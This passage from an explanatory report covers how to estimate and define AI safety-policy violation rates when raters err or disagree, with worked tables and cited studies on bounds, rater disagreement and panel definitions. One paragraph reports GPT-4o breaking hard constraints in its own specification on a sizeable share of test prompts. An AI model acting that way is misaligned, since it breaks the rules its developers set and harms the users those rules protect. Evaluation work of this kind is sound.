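Egami and Shin present the choice as a trade. Prediction-powered inference needs correct reference labels, while their method needs assumptions about every rater's errors.

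### A range instead of a single figure

An evaluator who cannot measure the reviewers' error rates may still be able to put bounds on them. Suppose the evaluator is confident that the reviewers catch at least 80% of violations and wrongly flag at most 4% of acceptable responses. The table shows the true violation rate that would produce a reported rate of 6.4% under different error rates within those bounds.

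| Reviewers' sensitivity | False-positive rate 0% | False-positive rate 2% | False-positive rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 7.1% | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

The evaluator would report a range of 2.5% to 8.0%, plus a margin for sampling error. Most of its width comes from the false-positive rate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, give the two ends directly:

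lowest true rate = (reported rate − highest false-positive rate) / (1 − highest false-positive rate)

highest true rate = reported rate / lowest sensitivity.

The formulas hold even if raters share mistakes. Without limits on the error rates, however, every true violation rate from 0% to 100% fits any set of labels. Assuming only that raters flag violations at least as often as they flag acceptable responses does not narrow this range, because raters could still flag both equally often.

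Chen, Rambachan and Tamer tested the method on 1,000 texts, 65% of which were toxic according to labels that experts had adjudicated. Three human raters caught between 79% and 86% of the toxic texts and wrongly flagged between 7% and 20% of the rest, so they were much less accurate than the reviewers in the example. The test itself used three language models as raters and, with cautious limits on their error rates, put the toxic share between 46.8% and 74.4%. GPT-4 alone determined both ends of that range, so the two weaker models did not narrow it. The limits on error rates came from the adjudicated labels, so if the adjudicators were wrong, the range may be too.

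Evaluators sometimes report the rate under several judges. In *BMMS* (2026), GPT-4o violated hard constraints in its own specification on 35.0%, 22.5% or 42.5% of 40 test prompts, depending on the judge. The range shows how much the choice of judge matters, but the true rate could fall outside it, because all three judges may make the same mistakes.

### Responses without a true label

All of these remedies assume that each response has a true label, even if nobody has recorded it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that describes how the company's models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. The paper attributes most of the disagreements to different readings of the Spec's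 principles, not to oversights. For example, the models disagreed about whether deliberately giving only part of the information breaks the principle of being factual, and better reviewers cannot settle that question if the Spec doesn't answer it.

On one view, such disagreement is still noise to remove. A policy's owner can decide what an unclear rule means, so the true label is whatever the owner would decide after careful thought, and reviewers who label differently are mistaken. Cases can be unclear on this view, as long as someone has the authority to settle them. The view also fits many real disagreements, such as those caused by raters judging the wrong part of the conversation. A developer also has to either release or block a response, so somebody must eventually choose one label.

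On the other view, disagreement between raters is information. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that how to treat disagreement depends on the task. If people are counting the words in a document, a different answer is an error. If guidelines can define a pattern but some cases remain ambiguous, reasonable people will sometimes differ. If the task draws on people's own beliefs, as in deciding whether a text is sexist, Kraus and Kroll expect a spread of answers and no single correct one. They still don't consider every label equally valid, because people make careless mistakes in subjective tasks too.

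A safety policy can contain all three kinds of task. Raters can observe whether a response names a drug dose, but whether it demeans a religious group is partly a matter of values. Oesterling and colleagues also found disagreements caused by ambiguity in the policy. Some raters flagged a chatbot that changed the subject instead of objecting to a harmful remark, and the policy did not make clear whether changing the subject was enough. The researchers recommend better training to reduce mistakes, clearer wording to resolve ambiguity and deliberation to address conflicts of values. They acknowledge that ambiguity and conflicts of values are hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

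Experts do not necessarily agree more than other raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between responses, was between 0.09 and 0.30. Agreement was worst on whether a response made the limits of an AI's role clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a score of 2 on this scale, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another accepted any response that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. An average of their scores would not reflect either psychiatrist's standard.

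That example supports both views. The disagreement was systematic, so adding more psychiatrists of the same kind would not have averaged it away. But a policy owner could remove most of it with one sentence saying whether the reminder is compulsory. The owner would then be choosing between the psychiatrists' standards rather than discovering which psychiatrist was right.

Chew and colleagues propose a way to test which view suits a dataset. People judge whether one another's labels are valid, and a statistical model divides the variation in those judgments among the items, the people who wrote the labels, the people who judged them, and particular pairs of people. If most of the variation comes from the items, the task probably has one correct answer per item and some hard cases. If most comes from the labellers and pairs, people are probably applying different but stable interpretations.

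They tested this on 500 sentence pairs that four people had labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other, and concluded that individual truths describe the task better. But their own criterion requires the variance from labellers and from pairs of judge and labeller to dominate, and these were only 0.02 and 0.23, compared with 1.16 for the people judging and 0.94 for items. The variance for the people judging may be large only because some of the four were stricter than others. More persuasively, the odds of departing from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items, yet people were less likely to reject their own labels on those items two months later. Chew and colleagues call their diagnostic "evidence toward, not a proof of" real variation in interpretation, since two people may also agree because they share a shortcut or the same training.

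A middle position is to judge labels by the written rule. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) checks whether a decision can be derived from the policy, whatever label a human gave. A model must cite a rule before it rates how defensible the decision is. An evaluator could use the same idea to count clear violations, clearly acceptable responses, and responses for which the rule supports either label. If 3% were clear violations and 4% could get either label, the violation rate would be between 3% and 7%, depending on how the policy's owner settled those cases. The model that checks the derivations is still a rater and can misread the rule.

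### Naming the quantity

Many evaluators avoid the dispute by stating exactly what they estimate. They can report "the share of responses that a majority of three trained reviewers would call a violation under the June version of the policy" instead of "the violation rate". That share is well defined even if some responses have no true label, and the methods in the earlier sections can correct a judge's rate toward it.

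The definition has to include the panel size and the voting rule. Suppose every trained reviewer flags the same 3% of responses, each reviewer has a 40% chance of flagging any given response in another 4%, and nobody flags the rest.

| Quantity | Rate |
|---|---|
| Share that one randomly chosen reviewer would flag | 4.6% |
| Share that a majority of three would flag | 4.4% |
| Share that a majority of nine would flag | 4.1% |
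| Share that a majority of all trained reviewers would flag | 3.0% |
| Share that at least one of nine would flag | 7.0% |

None of these figures is a mistake, but two companies that chose different rows could not compare their rates. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) warns that when several labels are defensible, checking a judge against one label per response can mislead. In the example, a judge that flagged none of the 4% would match the majority of all reviewers on every one of those responses but disagree with a panel of three on about a third of them.

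The definition must also say whose judgment counts. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines the quantity by a target population of raters, who may differ from the people the evaluator recruited. Crowd workers tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, while the users of a healthcare chatbot may be older. Suppose younger raters flag 4% of responses and older raters flag 8%. A panel in which 80% of raters are younger gives a rate of 4.8%, but reweighting the same labels to a population in which 70% are older gives 6.8%. Reweighting works only if the evaluator has recorded the relevant rater characteristics.

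If we report the share that reviewers would flag, we no longer claim to measure violations themselves. In the first example, 6.4% is the correct value of that share, and the reviewers' 19 wrong flags count as correct by definition. A majority rule also discards minority views. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some responses unsafe that the overall majority called safe.

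A precise definition can even make a measure less useful. Kraus and Kroll recall researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and pursued agreement between raters so intently that *America's Funniest Home Videos* landed in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters agreed on a classification that few viewers would have accepted. An evaluator who defines the panel's labels as correct therefore needs some outside check, such as asking affected users or independent experts whether the flagged responses are ones the policy was meant to prevent.
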